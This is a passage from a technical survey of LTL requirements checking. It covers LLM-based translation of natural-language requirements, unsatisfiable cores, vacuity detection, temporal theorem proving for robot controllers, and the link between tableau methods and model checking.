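| satisfiable, not valid, but with the wrong meaning | 71.6% | no |

So the tests miss most errors. In a sample of 100 missed errors, 41 gave an operator the wrong scope, such as (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r), and 28 confused similar operators, such as until and weak until. The tests were more useful during training. Quansah and Bonnah rewarded the translator for formulas that passed, and without that reward the share of correct outputs dropped from 27.8 to 18.2 per cent.

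### LTLGuard

*LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks whole sets of requirements as well as single formulas. It is built for language models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a company's own machines. To translate each sentence into LTL, the tool finds similar sentences in a store of translated examples and adds them to the prompt. It restricts the model's output to the grammar of LTL and returns any remaining syntax errors to the model for correction. BLACK, the SAT-based tableau solver, then tests whether the formulas can all be true together. If they cannot, LTLGuard shows the engineer which ones conflict and asks the model to try again.

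In the best setting, Qwen2.5-14B produced a formula equivalent to the expected one for 78.6 per cent of the 70 test sentences, compared with 68.5 per cent without any of the aids. Weaker models gained more, with one going from 7.1 to 40.0 per cent. Adding only the LTL grammar to the prompt made every model worse.

LTLGuard scored 75.0 per cent on a harder published set of 36 sentences, but 15 of these had the same structure as an example in its store. When Andresel and colleagues removed the overlapping examples, the score fell to 50.0 per cent, which is a fairer estimate of its accuracy on unfamiliar phrasing. Some of the errors come from ambiguous sentences. "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" can mean that c must follow when both are false, or when at least one is false. Only the second reading counts as correct in the benchmark, and without the matching example LTLGuard's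 translation used the first. When Andresel and colleagues also accepted plausible alternative readings, the score without the overlapping examples was 63.9 per cent.

These figures concern translation. The test of the consistency check itself was much smaller, and the robot's own conflict makes it easier to follow.

### A contradiction and its core

R1 = G(low → F dock) and R4 = G ¬dock conflict only once the battery runs low, so a solver finds R1 ∧ R4 satisfiable. Together they are equivalent to G ¬dock ∧ G ¬low, which requires that the battery never run low, although neither requirement limits how much power the robot may use.

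The engineers probably didn't mean that, because a long enough trial will drain any battery. They can express this by adding F low. R1 ∧ R4 ∧ F low is unsatisfiable, and removing any one of the three conjuncts restores consistency.

An unsatisfiable core of a contradictory set of requirements is a contradictory subset. It is minimal if removing any one member makes it consistent. For the set {R1, R2, R3, R4, F low}, the only minimal core is {R1, R4, F low}, so the engineers can ignore R2 and R3 while repairing the conflict.

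The engineers can use the core to locate the problem, but they still have to choose a repair. They could suspend R1 during the trial and send someone to collect the robot. They could end the trial before the battery runs low, which would make F low false. Or they could weaken R4 so that the robot has to stay out only until its battery first runs low.

LTLGuard's test case has exactly this form. Its three sentences were "every request must be granted", "requests will not be granted" and "some request will be made". The tool translated them as

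G(request → F granted) ∧ G ¬granted ∧ F request

which is the robot's conflict with request in place of low and granted in place of dock. BLACK found it unsatisfiable, so the tool detected a real contradiction in the sentences.

Andresel and colleagues then reworded the second sentence in five ways that should not have changed its meaning. The model translated "no request shall be granted" and "requests shall not be granted" as G ¬request, which means that nobody ever makes a request. The formulas were still unsatisfiable, but now because G ¬request contradicts F request. The first sentence was no longer part of the conflict, although an engineer would expect it to be. A core that doesn't fit the sentences is a good sign that the translation is wrong.

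The check caught this mistake only because the wrong formula contradicted another sentence, "some request will be made". Without that sentence, G(request → F granted) ∧ G ¬request is satisfiable, and the wrong formula would have passed. On two other rewordings, in the setting that had translated best, the model got each of the three formulas right but joined them with "or" instead of "and". The result is satisfiable, so the check misses the contradiction. A program that keeps the formulas separate and joins them with "and" would avoid this.

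Andresel and colleagues conclude that consistency checking plays an essential role in detecting conflicts and mistranslations. Their evidence is one set of three sentences, plus five variants of one of those sentences, so it shows that the check can work but not how often it would.

### Finding the core

The simplest way to find a minimal core is to remove the requirements one at a time. If the rest is still contradictory, the requirement was not needed and stays out. If the rest is consistent, the requirement goes back in. For the robot:

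| Requirement removed | Requirements left | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | R2, R3, R4, F low | consistent | put R1 back |
| R2 | R1, R3, R4, F low | contradictory | leave R2 out |
| R3 | R1, R4, F low | contradictory | leave R3 out |
| R4 | R1, F low | consistent | put R4 back |
| F low | R1, R4 | consistent | put F low back |

The set {R1, R4, F low} remains after one call to the solver for each requirement. Any solver will work, since the method uses only its yes-or-no answers.

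Cores are often much smaller than the whole set, so Narizzano and colleagues split the set in half. If one half is contradictory on its own, it contains a core and the program can discard the other half. If both halves are consistent, every core includes formulas from both, so the program reduces one half while keeping the other fixed, then swaps their roles. Splitting can take more calls when the core lies across both halves, as with the robot's five formulas, which take seven calls instead of five.

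It helps a great deal on large sets. Narizzano and colleagues tried both methods on 559 contradictory sets of requirements, which they generated randomly from patterns, allowing ten minutes for each. The typical core had only two requirements.

| Requirements in the set | Number of sets | Cores found by single removal | Cores found by halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83 | 43 | 81 |
| 120 | 147 | 34 | 138 |
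| 240 | 210 | 12 | 168 |

With 480 requirements, neither method finished in time.

Both methods return one core, which depends on the order of the requirements. If the robot's specification also contains G F dock, which requires the robot to return to its dock again and again, there are two minimal cores, {R1, R4, F low} and {R4, G F dock}. If the program tries to remove R1 first, it can do so because R4 and G F dock still conflict, and it returns the second core. If it tries to remove G F dock first, it returns the first core. An engineer who sees only the first core might drop F low, but the set would still be contradictory.

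Barnat, Bauch and colleagues (2015), in *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems*, therefore look for all minimal cores. Their program starts from the single requirements and from the full set, and works upwards and downwards between them. Every subset of a consistent set is consistent, and every set that includes a contradictory one is contradictory, so each answer settles many other cases. In one of their examples, four requirements describe an aircraft's cabin heating:

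1. Requests for heat keep coming, and each one is eventually granted.
2. Fuel is finite, so the heating eventually stops for good.
3. At some point an override command ends all requests.
4. A further rule fixes the timing of requests and heating.

The fourth requirement is contradictory by itself, so the program skips every other set containing it. It then finds that the first conflicts with the second and, separately, with the third. Even with this skipping, the worst case is exponential. Barnat and colleagues tested up to 15 random formulas, and the median and longest running times both grew exponentially with the number of formulas.

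Some solvers can extract a core from their own search, which saves repeated calls. One common technique gives each requirement a switch, an extra proposition that implies it. A SAT solver that assumes all the switches are on can report which ones it used to reach a contradiction. The resulting core need not be minimal, but the removal method can then minimise it, starting from a much smaller set. *Computing unsatisfiable cores for LTLf specifications* (2022) gives four algorithms for LTL on finite traces, all adapted from existing solvers. Two of them, one based on binary decision diagrams and one on a proof method called temporal resolution, can also find a core with the fewest possible members.

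### When a consistent set says too little

The answer for R1 to R4 was "satisfiable", but the solver could justify it with a trace on which nothing ever happens. Several further queries test whether the specification is any use. Here they are for R1:

| Question | Formula for the solver | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can R1 be true at all? | R1 | satisfiable |
| Does R1 rule anything out? | ¬R1 | satisfiable |
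| Can all the requirements hold together? | R1 ∧ R2 ∧ R3 ∧ R4 | satisfiable |
| Does R1 add anything to the others? | R2 ∧ R3 ∧ R4 ∧ ¬R1 | satisfiable |
| Can the battery ever run low, as R1 supposes? | R1 ∧ R2 ∧ R3 ∧ R4 ∧ F low | **unsatisfiable** |

The desired answer to every query is "satisfiable", so an engineer should look into any "unsatisfiable" result. Only the last query reveals the problem with R4.

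The query ¬R1 tests for validity. The fourth query tests whether R1 is redundant, that is, whether the other requirements entail it. This is an entailment check like those in the introduction. Adding G F dock to R1, R2 and R3 would make R1 redundant, because a robot that keeps returning to its dock also returns after every low battery. Redundancy can be a sign that somebody copied a line and forgot to change it, but it can also be deliberate, as when two departments both want to see their own requirement in the document. Either way, whoever later edits one of the two requirements needs to know about the other. As with any entailment check, the answer means little unless the other requirements are consistent.

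The last query tests for vacuity. A requirement is vacuously true when it holds only because the situation it describes never occurs, as R1 does when the battery never runs low. The idea comes from model checking, where a successful check can mislead for the same reason. Armoni, Fix and colleagues (2003), in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*, cite several years of experience verifying new hardware designs at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, where vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment.

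Armoni and colleagues describe a mechanical way to find the vacuous cases, for requirements in which no part occurs both with and without a negation. The method replaces one part of the formula with true or false, whichever makes the whole formula harder to satisfy. If the new formula still holds, the replaced part made no difference. In G(low → F dock), replacing F dock with false gives G ¬low, and replacing low with true gives G F dock. R1 is therefore vacuous if the battery never runs low, or if the robot keeps returning to its dock forever regardless of the battery.

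Barnat and colleagues turn these cases into extra conditions on the specification. For R1, there must be a run on which the battery runs low and a run on which the robot eventually stops docking. These may be different runs, so a program should test each condition separately against the full set of requirements. Joining the conditions into one formula could produce a false alarm, for instance if a robot can run out of battery in one mission and receive a request in another but never do both in the same mission. They prove that a minimal conflict never contains more than one such condition, so separate tests miss no conflicts.

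An engineer can also check whether the requirements are compatible with a given scenario. VALU3S's *Formal Requirements Validation* describes a method that does this by LTL satisfiability. For example, to check whether the robot can serve a customer after its battery runs low, we can test whether R1 ∧ R2 ∧ R3 ∧ F(low ∧ F(request ∧ F deliver)) is satisfiable. It is, and the solver returns an example to inspect.

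### What the solver is not told

A solver knows nothing about the world except what the formulas state. Suppose that the robot must be at its dock whenever its battery is low, must deliver whenever there is a request, and will at some point have a low battery and a request at the same time:

G(low → dock) ∧ G(request → deliver) ∧ F(low ∧ request)

The solver finds this formula satisfiable because the robot can hand over a parcel while at its dock. If the delivery point is in another room, the engineers have to add G ¬(dock ∧ deliver), which makes the formula unsatisfiable. Barnat and colleagues give a similar example in which one proposition means that a number is below 5 and another that the same number is above 10. If a requirement relies on these propositions never being true together, the engineers have to add that constraint as a formula.

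Misspelt names cause the same kind of trouble. If R4 contains G ¬docked while R1 uses dock, the solver treats the two names as unrelated propositions and the conflict with F low disappears. Vuotto (2018), in *Consistency Checking of Functional Requirements*, proposes a simple test that needs no solver. The test links every two requirements that share a variable and, if the set falls into separate groups, shows the smallest group to the user. The misspelling here puts R4 in a group by itself.

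The test would also flag the correct version of the robot's specification. R1 and R4 mention only the battery and the dock, while R2 and R3 mention only requests, deliveries and the door, so no requirement constrains how charging and delivering affect each other. Adding G ¬(dock ∧ deliver) would connect the two groups.

### Checks on a robot arm and an aeroplane

Narizzano and colleagues checked the consistency of the requirements for the controller of a real robot arm, a Trossen Robotics WidowX with a gripper. The arm has to find an object, grab it, drop it into a bucket without touching the bucket, and stop after a collision or an alarm. The specification has 75 requirements over 14 true-or-false signals and 20 numerical ones, such as joint speeds and forces. Their program replaces each comparison between a numerical signal and a fixed threshold with propositions, and adds formulas that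 stop incompatible propositions from being true together.

The model checker NuSMV found the 75 requirements consistent in 37.1 seconds. Narizzano and colleagues then made six faulty versions of the specification, and NuSMV reported a contradiction in each, taking between 1.7 and 50.4 seconds. The two faults it detected fastest made it impossible to start the system. One of them required the arm not to be idle in its initial state, although the original specification required it to be idle there. The other four involved conditions that interact over time, and each took at least 12 seconds to detect.

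One of these slower faults repeats the robot's battery problem. The original specification limits the speed of a joint to 10 degrees per second when an object is closer than 20 centimetres. The fault requires more than 15.5 degrees per second whenever the arm moves. The set is still consistent, because a trace in which nothing comes near the moving arm satisfies every requirement. The contradiction appeared only after Narizzano and colleagues added a second requirement, that at some point the arm moves with an object 10 centimetres away. Without a requirement like this, a consistency check would have passed a specification that the arm could not follow near an obstacle.

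The faults were planted in a specification that originally had no contradictions, so the study gives little evidence of how often engineers write contradictory requirements. It shows, however, that 75 realistic requirements take seconds to check, so a team could repeat the check after every edit.

Some solvers can also check larger sets. On 320 random sets of 8 to 64 requirements, with a ten-minute limit for each, Aalta solved 205, pltl 84, the better of two NuSMV encodings 77, and Leviathan, which builds Reynolds's tree explicitly, 40. The comparison did not include BLACK. In a separate test, Aalta handled sets of up to 1,920 requirements. Narizzano and colleagues nevertheless used NuSMV for the arm, because Aalta sometimes failed for no reported reason.

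Barnat and colleagues, who worked with the aerospace company Honeywell, report a smaller case of 13 requirements for landing an aeroplane. A requirements engineer wrote them to try out the method, and the program found unintended redundancies and contradictions. One redundant requirement is that a plane which is not landing is above the ground. This follows from two others, that a plane which is not landing flies faster than 200 miles per hour and that a plane on the ground goes no faster than that. Another requirement, that the undercarriage is down at some point while the plane is flying faster than 200 miles per hour, contradicts the requirement that it be retracted at that speed.

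After removing such requirements, Barnat and colleagues looked for gaps in the rest. They estimated how much of the behaviour allowed by the assumptions about flight was covered by the requirements, and had the program suggest simple formulas that would cover more. A solver can show that requirements conflict or repeat one another, but this step cannot be fully automatic because only the people who want the system can decide whether a missing requirement matters.

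## Proving that specified behaviour meets a requirement

To prove that a robot's specified behaviour S meets a requirement R, the tableau must show that no trace satisfies S ∧ ¬R. If the tableau for S ∧ ¬R accepts a branch, that branch describes a permitted run that breaks the requirement. A consistency check, by contrast, succeeds when some trace satisfies all the requirements.

### A robot that stays halted

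Suppose a safety controller has halted the delivery robot, and whenever the robot is halted at one step, it is also halted at the next. The requirement is that the robot stays halted forever.

S = halted ∧ G(halted → X halted)

R = G halted

The negated requirement is F ¬halted, so S ∧ ¬R has the same form as the earlier formula about the robot that can never leave its dock. Writing N for G(halted → X halted), the tree tableau begins like this:

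```
halted ∧ N ∧ F ¬halted
halted,  N,  F ¬halted
halted,  halted → X halted,  X N,  F ¬halted
├── halted,  ¬halted,  X N,  F ¬halted          crossed by CONTRADICTION
└── halted,  X halted,  X N,  F ¬halted
    ├── halted,  X halted,  X N,  ¬halted       crossed by CONTRADICTION
    └── halted,  X halted,  X N,  X F ¬halted   poised
```

TRANSITION turns the poised label into {halted, N, F ¬halted}, the same label as on the second line, so steps 1 and 2 repeat step 0. PRUNE crosses the branch at step 2 because ¬halted never becomes true on it, so S entails R.

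Contradictions alone can prove any single case of this requirement. To show that the robot is halted at step 2, we test S ∧ ¬X X halted, and the tableau closes at step 2 because halted and ¬halted contradict each other. But G halted covers infinitely many steps, and when we test its negation, the tableau can always postpone ¬halted to a later step. The proof therefore needs the eventuality test, the tableau's counterpart of induction, as it did for the robot at its dock.

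Now let the behaviour include a reset button, so that the robot stays halted only while nobody presses it:

S′ = halted ∧ G((halted ∧ ¬reset) → X halted)

The tableau for S′ ∧ F ¬halted accepts a branch in which somebody presses reset at step 0 and the robot is moving from step 1 onwards. The designer has to decide whether the button or the requirement is wrong. If the button should stay, S′ entails the weaker requirement (halted U reset) ∨ G halted, under which the robot stays halted until a reset, or forever if none comes.

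### A foraging robot written as formulas

Most robots need a longer S. *Deductive verification of simple foraging robotic behaviours* (Behdenna, Dixon and Fisher, 2009) models a robot that leaves its nest, looks for food and brings it back. The model is based on a controller that Liu, Winfield and colleagues had published for a swarm of such robots. It leaves out positions and movement and keeps nine phases, with one proposition for each. Four more propositions represent whether the robot has located food and whether its resting, search and scanning times are over.

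| Phase now | Condition | Phase at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| rest | resting time not over | rest |
| rest | resting time over | leave |
| leave | | walk |
| walk | search time not over, no food located | walk |
| walk | search time not over, food located | approach |
| approach | search time not over, food still located | approach or grab |
| approach | search time not over, food lost | scan |
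| scan | search time not over, food located | approach |
| scan | search and scanning times not over, no food located | scan |
| scan | search time not over, scanning time over, no food located | walk |
| walk, approach or scan | search time over | home |
| home | | home or rest |
| grab | | carry |
| carry | | carry or deposit |
| deposit | | rest |

Each row becomes a formula that must always hold. For example, the fifth row is G((walk ∧ ¬timeup ∧ food) → X approach), where timeup means that the search time is over. The row with three starting phases gives three formulas, so the table gives 17 in total. S also needs formulas that keep the robot in exactly one phase at a time, because the logic alone would allow it to rest and grab at the same step. One formula requires at least one phase to hold, and 36 more each prevent a pair of phases from holding together.

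These formulas still allow a robot that picks up food and carries it forever, since carry may follow carry. Behdenna and colleagues therefore added ten assumptions. Three of them say that the resting, search and scanning times run out again and again, and three reset those timers. The other four are:

- home → F rest
- carry → F deposit
- walk → F(walk ∧ food ∧ ¬timeup)
- approach → F grab

Using these, they first proved by hand that the robot deposits food infinitely often, G F deposit, by ruling out every loop that avoids the nest delivery. For instance, the robot cannot cycle through rest, leave, walk and home forever, because a walking robot must eventually locate food with search time left, and it then enters the approach phase.

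The prover TRP++ proved the same result in 0.084 seconds on a desktop computer of the time, by showing that S ∧ F G ¬deposit is unsatisfiable. It also showed that the robot must visit every phase infinitely often except scan and home, which it may never need.

How much this proves depends on the assumptions. The walk and approach formulas assume that a searching robot will find food and that a robot heading for food will get some. Behdenna and colleagues justify this by probability, arguing that if each attempt has some chance of success and the robot keeps trying, it will succeed eventually. They also tried a different set of assumptions, with walk → F approach and approach → F grab. When they removed those two formulas, G F rest ∧ G ¬deposit became satisfiable, so the robot could keep returning to its nest forever without bringing anything. The theorem is about the control logic and does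 not cover an arena where the food runs out.

### More robots and more food

To model several robots, Behdenna and colleagues copied all the formulas and gave each robot its own propositions. Each food item could be in the arena, held by a particular robot, or in the nest. Items returned to the arena only once all had reached the nest. The hardest requirement was that robots grab every item again and again.

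| Robots | Food items | Propositions | Combined states, at most | Time to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 19 | 81 | 1.8 s |
| 2 | 2 | 34 | 1,296 | 24.6 s |
| 2 | 3 | 38 | 5,184 | more than 10 minutes |

TRP++ still answered easier questions with two robots and three items, but its running times were erratic. It needed 0.8 seconds to show that robot 1 must deposit food at some point, and 84 seconds to show the same for robot 2. The robots are identical, so the difference must come from the order of the search. The largest case has only a few thousand combined states, so the difficulty lies in how the prover handles the formulas. Behdenna and colleagues report that the many assumptions containing F take the most computation.

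The proofs revealed a difference between designs. With one robot and two items that reappear in the arena as soon as they reach the nest, the robot can collect the same item forever and never touch the other. The requirement that held earlier for two items therefore fails here, and the prover found this in 0.035 seconds.

Behdenna and colleagues also added counters for energy. A robot that starts each trip with ten units and loses one per move always drops to five units at some point, but it does not always drop to four. The shortest successful trip therefore takes five moves.

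Formulas that link robots to food are easy to get wrong. In the two-robot version, a robot holds an item exactly when it is grabbing, carrying or depositing. The general version has "approaching" in place of "carrying", surely by mistake. Under this version, a robot that grabs an item must still hold it at the next step, when it is carrying, but a carrying robot holds nothing. So no robot could ever grab food, while the assumptions say that every robot will. The specification would therefore be unsatisfiable and would entail every formula. The prover was evidently not run on that version, since it found many of the queries satisfiable.

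For larger swarms, Behdenna and colleagues used first-order temporal logic, where a formula can apply to every robot x, so one copy of the rules covers any number of robots. The prover TSPASS took under a second to settle each of the eight questions about such a swarm without food. But those robots do not interact, so the answers add little to those for a single robot.

Food makes the robots interact, but it also causes a technical problem. "Robot x still holds item y at the next step" has two individuals under a temporal operator, which puts the formula outside the part of first-order temporal logic that Behdenna and colleagues knew to be decidable. They had to go back to separate formulas for each item. With two items, TSPASS finished every proof in under 1.2 seconds, but it returned no answer within ten minutes for any question where they expected a satisfying trace.

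### Temporal resolution

TRP++ and TSPASS use temporal resolution instead of tableaux. Temporal resolution also tests whether S ∧ ¬R is unsatisfiable, so for LTL it must give the same answer as a tableau. The prover first rewrites the formula as short clauses of four kinds, which say what holds at the start, what holds at every step, what follows at the next step, and what must eventually happen. It then combines pairs of clauses in which one contains a proposition and the other its negation. From "a or p" and "b or not p", for example, it derives "a or b". It continues until it reaches a contradiction at the start or can derive nothing new. An eventuality needs a further rule, as it does in a tableau. For the halted robot, the prover searches for a condition under which ¬halted can never happen, and finds halted, since each halted step leads to another. It concludes that F ¬halted cannot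 hold at a step where the robot is halted, which contradicts what holds at the start.

Behdenna and colleagues chose resolution because the robot's transition rules are already almost in the clause form that resolution uses, and because they knew of no working first-order tableau prover for temporal logic. The choice matters when a proof fails, because an accepted tableau branch is itself the run that breaks the requirement, whereas a resolution prover that finds no contradiction shows only that such a run exists.

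### Generating the specification from diagrams

Writing dozens of formulas by hand is slow and invites mistakes. In *Generating Logical Specifications from Requirements Models for Deduction-based Formal Verification*, Radosław Klimek (2014) proposes having a program generate S from activity diagrams, which software designers already draw to show the order of steps in a process. Designers may build these diagrams from only four patterns: a sequence, parallel activities, a branch and a loop. A logician writes temporal formulas for each pattern once, and the program reuses them, filling in the names of the actual activities. The designer adds a requirement Q by hand, and a prover uses semantic tableaux to test whether the conjunction of the generated formulas entails Q.

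When one pattern is nested inside another, the program replaces the inner pattern with "its first activity or its last activity". The insurance example below shows what this replacement leaves out.

A related system by Klimek, Szwed and Jedrusik connects an off-the-shelf editor for ArchiMate, a language for modelling businesses, to a formula generator and a tableau-based prover. In the activity-diagram paper, Klimek leaves choosing or building a prover as a separate task and takes the tableau rules from a 1998 course by Reiner Hähnle. The rules label each formula with the moment at which it holds. The rule for "always A" puts A at every later moment, the rule for "eventually A" creates a new moment with A, and a branch closes when it contains a contradiction. Klimek describes no rule for a repeating branch and no test for whether eventualities are fulfilled.

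Those omissions would be harmless in the minimal temporal logic K, which Klimek says the formulas belong to. K has "always" and "eventually" but assumes nothing about the order of moments. A moment need not be one of its own later moments, so G p → p is not valid in K: p may hold at all later moments but not now. G p → G G p is not valid either, because if one moment is later than the present and another is later than that one, the second need not be later than the present. K also has no X, so it cannot express the rule that a halted robot is halted at the next step. Each new moment in a K tableau has formulas with one fewer layer of temporal operators, so every branch ends by itself. Accordingly, in *Towards a Pattern-based Automatic Generation of Logical Specifications for Software Models*, Klimek (2014) gives the ease of building a tableau prover as a reason for choosing this logic.

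A proof in K carries over to LTL, because a formula valid in K is true on every arrangement of moments, and the steps of a trace are one such arrangement. The converse fails, so an open branch in K may describe an arrangement that no robot's run can have. A K prover therefore cannot find many LTL proofs, including every one that needs induction.

However, Klimek's own example closes a tableau for the claim that if a always leads to b, and b always leads to c, then a always leads to c. This is valid in LTL but not in K, where a state satisfying c may not be accessible from the state satisfying a. Klimek does not list the tableau rules, but they must assume that any state later than a later state is itself later.

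### The insurance example

Klimek's worked example is the handling of a car insurance claim. Two diagrams, one for the claim and one for towing the car, produce 30 formulas. Klimek states four requirements and reports that the tableau closed for all of them:

1. If the insurer is processing a claim, the client eventually gets a rental car.
2. If somebody calls for assistance, a test drive eventually takes place.
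3. The warning about a duplicate claim never coincides with renting a car.
4. The warning never coincides with towing the car.

Under the LTL definitions, the following trace satisfies all 30 formulas:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | application, supply of documents, call for assistance | start of repair | mechanical repairs, rental, towing, warning | final report | none |

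This trace breaks requirements 2, 3 and 4. The client gets a rental car and a tow at the moment of the warning, and nobody ever takes a test drive. The formulas permit this because the program represents the repair work, a nested pattern, by its first and last activities, the supply of documents and the test drive. The formulas keep the warning apart in time from those two activities but not from the rental in between. Since a proof in K would also have to hold on this trace, no sound tableau for either logic can close for these three requirements.

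The first requirement follows, but for a poor reason. Many of the generated formulas have no G in front, so they apply only to step 0. One of them rules out a claim at every step if there is no application at step 0. Another prevents an application and a claim from occurring at the same step. Together they rule out a claim at step 0. The requirement also lacks a G, so it holds only because its condition is false at step 0.

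Klimek (2014), in *A System for Deduction-based Formal Verification of Workflow-oriented Software Models*, applies the method to business processes and does put G in front of the formulas, which makes matters worse. The pattern "a, then b" becomes:

- G(a → F b)
- G(¬a → ¬F b)
- G ¬(a ∧ b)

If b happens at some step, a is false there, and the middle formula then implies that b does not happen from that step on. So b never happens, and therefore neither does a. The only traces that satisfy the sequence pattern are those on which neither activity happens. Klimek then proves that one activity always leads to another and that two activities never coincide. Both results are correct but vacuous, which the vacuity check from the previous section would have shown.

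The middle formula was presumably meant to express that b does not happen before a. In LTL that is ¬(¬a U (b ∧ ¬a)), which needs the until operator, and Klimek's patterns do not use that operator.

### Language models in the pipeline

Klimek (2025), in *RE-oriented Model Development with LLM Support and Deduction-based Verification*, adds a language model step before the formulas are generated. ChatGPT-4o marks the activities in a plain-English scenario and suggests which patterns connect them, and an analyst corrects the result. The formula generator then works as before on a larger version of the insurance example, except that the formulas for a sequence are now F a, G(a → F b) and G ¬(a ∧ b). Unlike the earlier formulas, these do not prevent the activities from happening.

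The case study poses two requirements. The first, that collecting documentary evidence always leads to a test drive, follows from the generated formulas. Evidence leads to a check on whether the car can move or to a cost estimate, either of these leads to the start of repairs or to the test drive, and repairs lead to a rental and then to the test drive. The second, that a private statement about minor damage and a call for assistance never happen at the same time, does not follow. If we add a new first step at which only these two things happen to any trace that satisfies the formulas, the formulas still hold, because they require certain activities to follow others but never prevent an activity from happening too early.

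Klimek names several existing provers that could run such tests, including InKreSAT for LTL, but its developers built it for K and three related logics, none of which includes induction. For first-order provers, which are easier to find, Klimek replaced "always" and "eventually" with "for all" and "there exists" when testing. If these quantifiers range over all moments alike, the translation loses the order of events. A prover would then accept that a robot which delivers one parcel will go on delivering parcels forever, because F deliver → G F deliver becomes "if there is a delivery at some moment, then for every moment there is a delivery at some moment". Because this translation can prove false statements about LTL, it is more dangerous for anyone relying on the proof than K, which fails to prove some true ones.

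## How tableau checking compares with model checking

Engineers verify robots with model checking far more often than with tableaux. They supply a system model, which describes the system's possible states and the transitions between them, and a program called a model checker tests whether every run of that model satisfies a requirement R. Although the two methods take different inputs, they are related, because a model checker for LTL builds a tableau as part of this test.

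### Searching for a run that breaks the requirement

Here is a small system model of the delivery robot, which starts in the state "working":

| State | True propositions | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| working | none | working, drained |
| drained | low | drained, docked |
| docked | dock | working |

R1 = G(low → F dock) requires that whenever the battery is low, the robot docks at that step or later. A run violates R1 if the battery is low at some step and the robot does not dock then or later, so ¬R1 is F(low ∧ G ¬dock). The model checker looks for such a run in three steps.

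1. It translates ¬R1 into a Büchi automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads an infinite trace one step at a time. Some of its states are accepting. The automaton accepts a trace if it can read the whole trace while visiting accepting states infinitely often.
2. It combines the automaton with the system model. Each state of the combination is a pair, made up of a state of the robot and a state of the automaton, which move together.
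3. It searches the reachable pairs for a cycle that contains an accepting state.

Two states, waiting and undocked, are enough for ¬R1. The automaton starts in waiting, and only undocked is accepting.

| From | Condition on the current step | To |
|---|---|---|
| waiting | none | waiting |
| waiting | low ∧ ¬dock | undocked |
| undocked | ¬dock | undocked |

When the battery is low, the automaton can keep waiting or move to the state undocked, guessing that the robot will never dock again. If the robot docks after that move, the automaton has no transition to take and cannot finish reading the trace.

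Five of the six possible pairs are reachable, and one of them, (drained, undocked), has a transition to itself. The model checker therefore reports that R1 fails and returns the run that goes from working to drained and stays there forever. This run is possible because nothing in the design makes a robot with a low battery go to its dock.

Suppose the designers remove the transition from drained to drained. The robot then docks one step after its battery runs low, so the automaton gets stuck every time it moves to undocked, and no accepting cycle remains. Because there are only finitely many pairs, any run that violated R1 would eventually repeat an accepting pair and so form an accepting cycle. R1 therefore holds on every run.

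The model checker SPIN lists the pairs individually, while NuSMV works on whole sets of them.

### The translation is a tableau construction

The automaton for ¬R1 comes straight out of Wolper's graph tableau. Starting from F(low ∧ G ¬dock), the construction produces two pre-states, with these labels:

- {F(low ∧ G ¬dock)}, which is the state called waiting
- {G ¬dock}, which is the state called undocked.

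Each poised node gives a transition, and these transitions are the three rows of the table above. From waiting, one poised node postpones the eventuality and leads back to waiting, and another contains low and ¬dock and leads to undocked. From undocked, the only poised node contains ¬dock and leads back to undocked.

The two methods handle eventualities differently. Wolper's rule E3 leaves some paths that never fulfil their eventualities, which is harmless when checking only whether a satisfying trace exists. In model checking, the path must also be a run of the system, so the automaton must accept exactly the paths that fulfil their eventualities. The translation therefore requires that, for each eventuality, the path pass infinitely often through a node that does not postpone it.

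The formula G F dock ∧ G F ¬dock describes a robot that is docked infinitely often and away infinitely often. The path must infinitely often visit both poised node a, where the robot is docked, and poised node b, where it is away. An automaton with several such conditions is a generalized Büchi automaton. The translator can turn it into an ordinary Büchi automaton by making two copies of it. A run moves from the first copy to the second when it visits a, and back to the first when it visits b.

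Wolper helped develop these translations. Rozier and Vardi (2007), in *LTL satisfiability checking*, trace the optimised versions to a 1995 algorithm by Gerth, Peled, Vardi and Wolper, which creates states only on demand. Later translators differ partly in which tableau nodes they turn into states. The translator SPOT uses the pre-states. For ¬R1, using pre-states gives two states, while using poised nodes would give three.

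The number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. For example, an automaton for "the robot visits each of n rooms at some point", F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ, needs at least 2ⁿ states, because its states must record which rooms the robot has already visited. For eight rooms the minimum is 256, and SPOT produced 258.

### Testing satisfiability with a model checker

Since a model checker contains a tableau, it can also decide satisfiability. To decide whether a formula A is satisfiable, it checks ¬A on a universal model, which is a system model that allows every possible trace over the propositions in question. The check fails exactly when some trace satisfies A, that is, when A is satisfiable.

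In NuSMV the universal model takes a few lines, which declare each proposition as a true-or-false variable and put no constraint on how it changes. To test whether R1, R4 = G ¬dock and F low are consistent, we check whether ¬(R1 ∧ R4 ∧ F low) holds on this model. NuSMV returns "true", which means that no trace satisfies all three, so they are inconsistent. Without F low, it returns "false" and a counterexample that satisfies both R1 and R4, such as the trace on which nothing ever happens.

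The universal model allows every trace, so the search is in effect a search of the automaton alone. This makes it a demanding test of the translators, and Rozier and Vardi used it to test eleven translation algorithms from nine tools. They found that the reduction itself can give the wrong answer when a translator outputs an empty automaton for an unsatisfiable formula, as some do. SPIN treats an empty automaton as no restriction, so when it combines one with the universal model, every trace is allowed and the formula looks satisfiable. Rozier and Vardi had to treat empty outputs as "unsatisfiable" themselves.

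*A Multi-Encoding Approach for LTL Symbolic Satisfiability Checking* (Rozier and Vardi, 2011) returns to the reduction of satisfiability checking to model checking, using 30 ways of describing the automaton to a symbolic model checker. None was best in every case, so Rozier and Vardi's tool runs several at once and takes the first answer.

The reduction does not work for some temporal logics, such as computation tree logic (CTL). CTL describes the branching choices open to a system, and each of its temporal operators follows A ("on all paths") or E ("on some path"). AG EF dock, for example, means that the robot can always get back to its dock. A CTL formula describes a whole tree of possible futures, and the universal model, which contains every possible future, is only one such tree. The formula AX dock, "the robot is at its dock at the next step on every path", is satisfiable, since a robot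 that always goes there next meets it. But its negation, EX ¬dock, holds on the universal model, so the test would wrongly report that AX dock is unsatisfiable.

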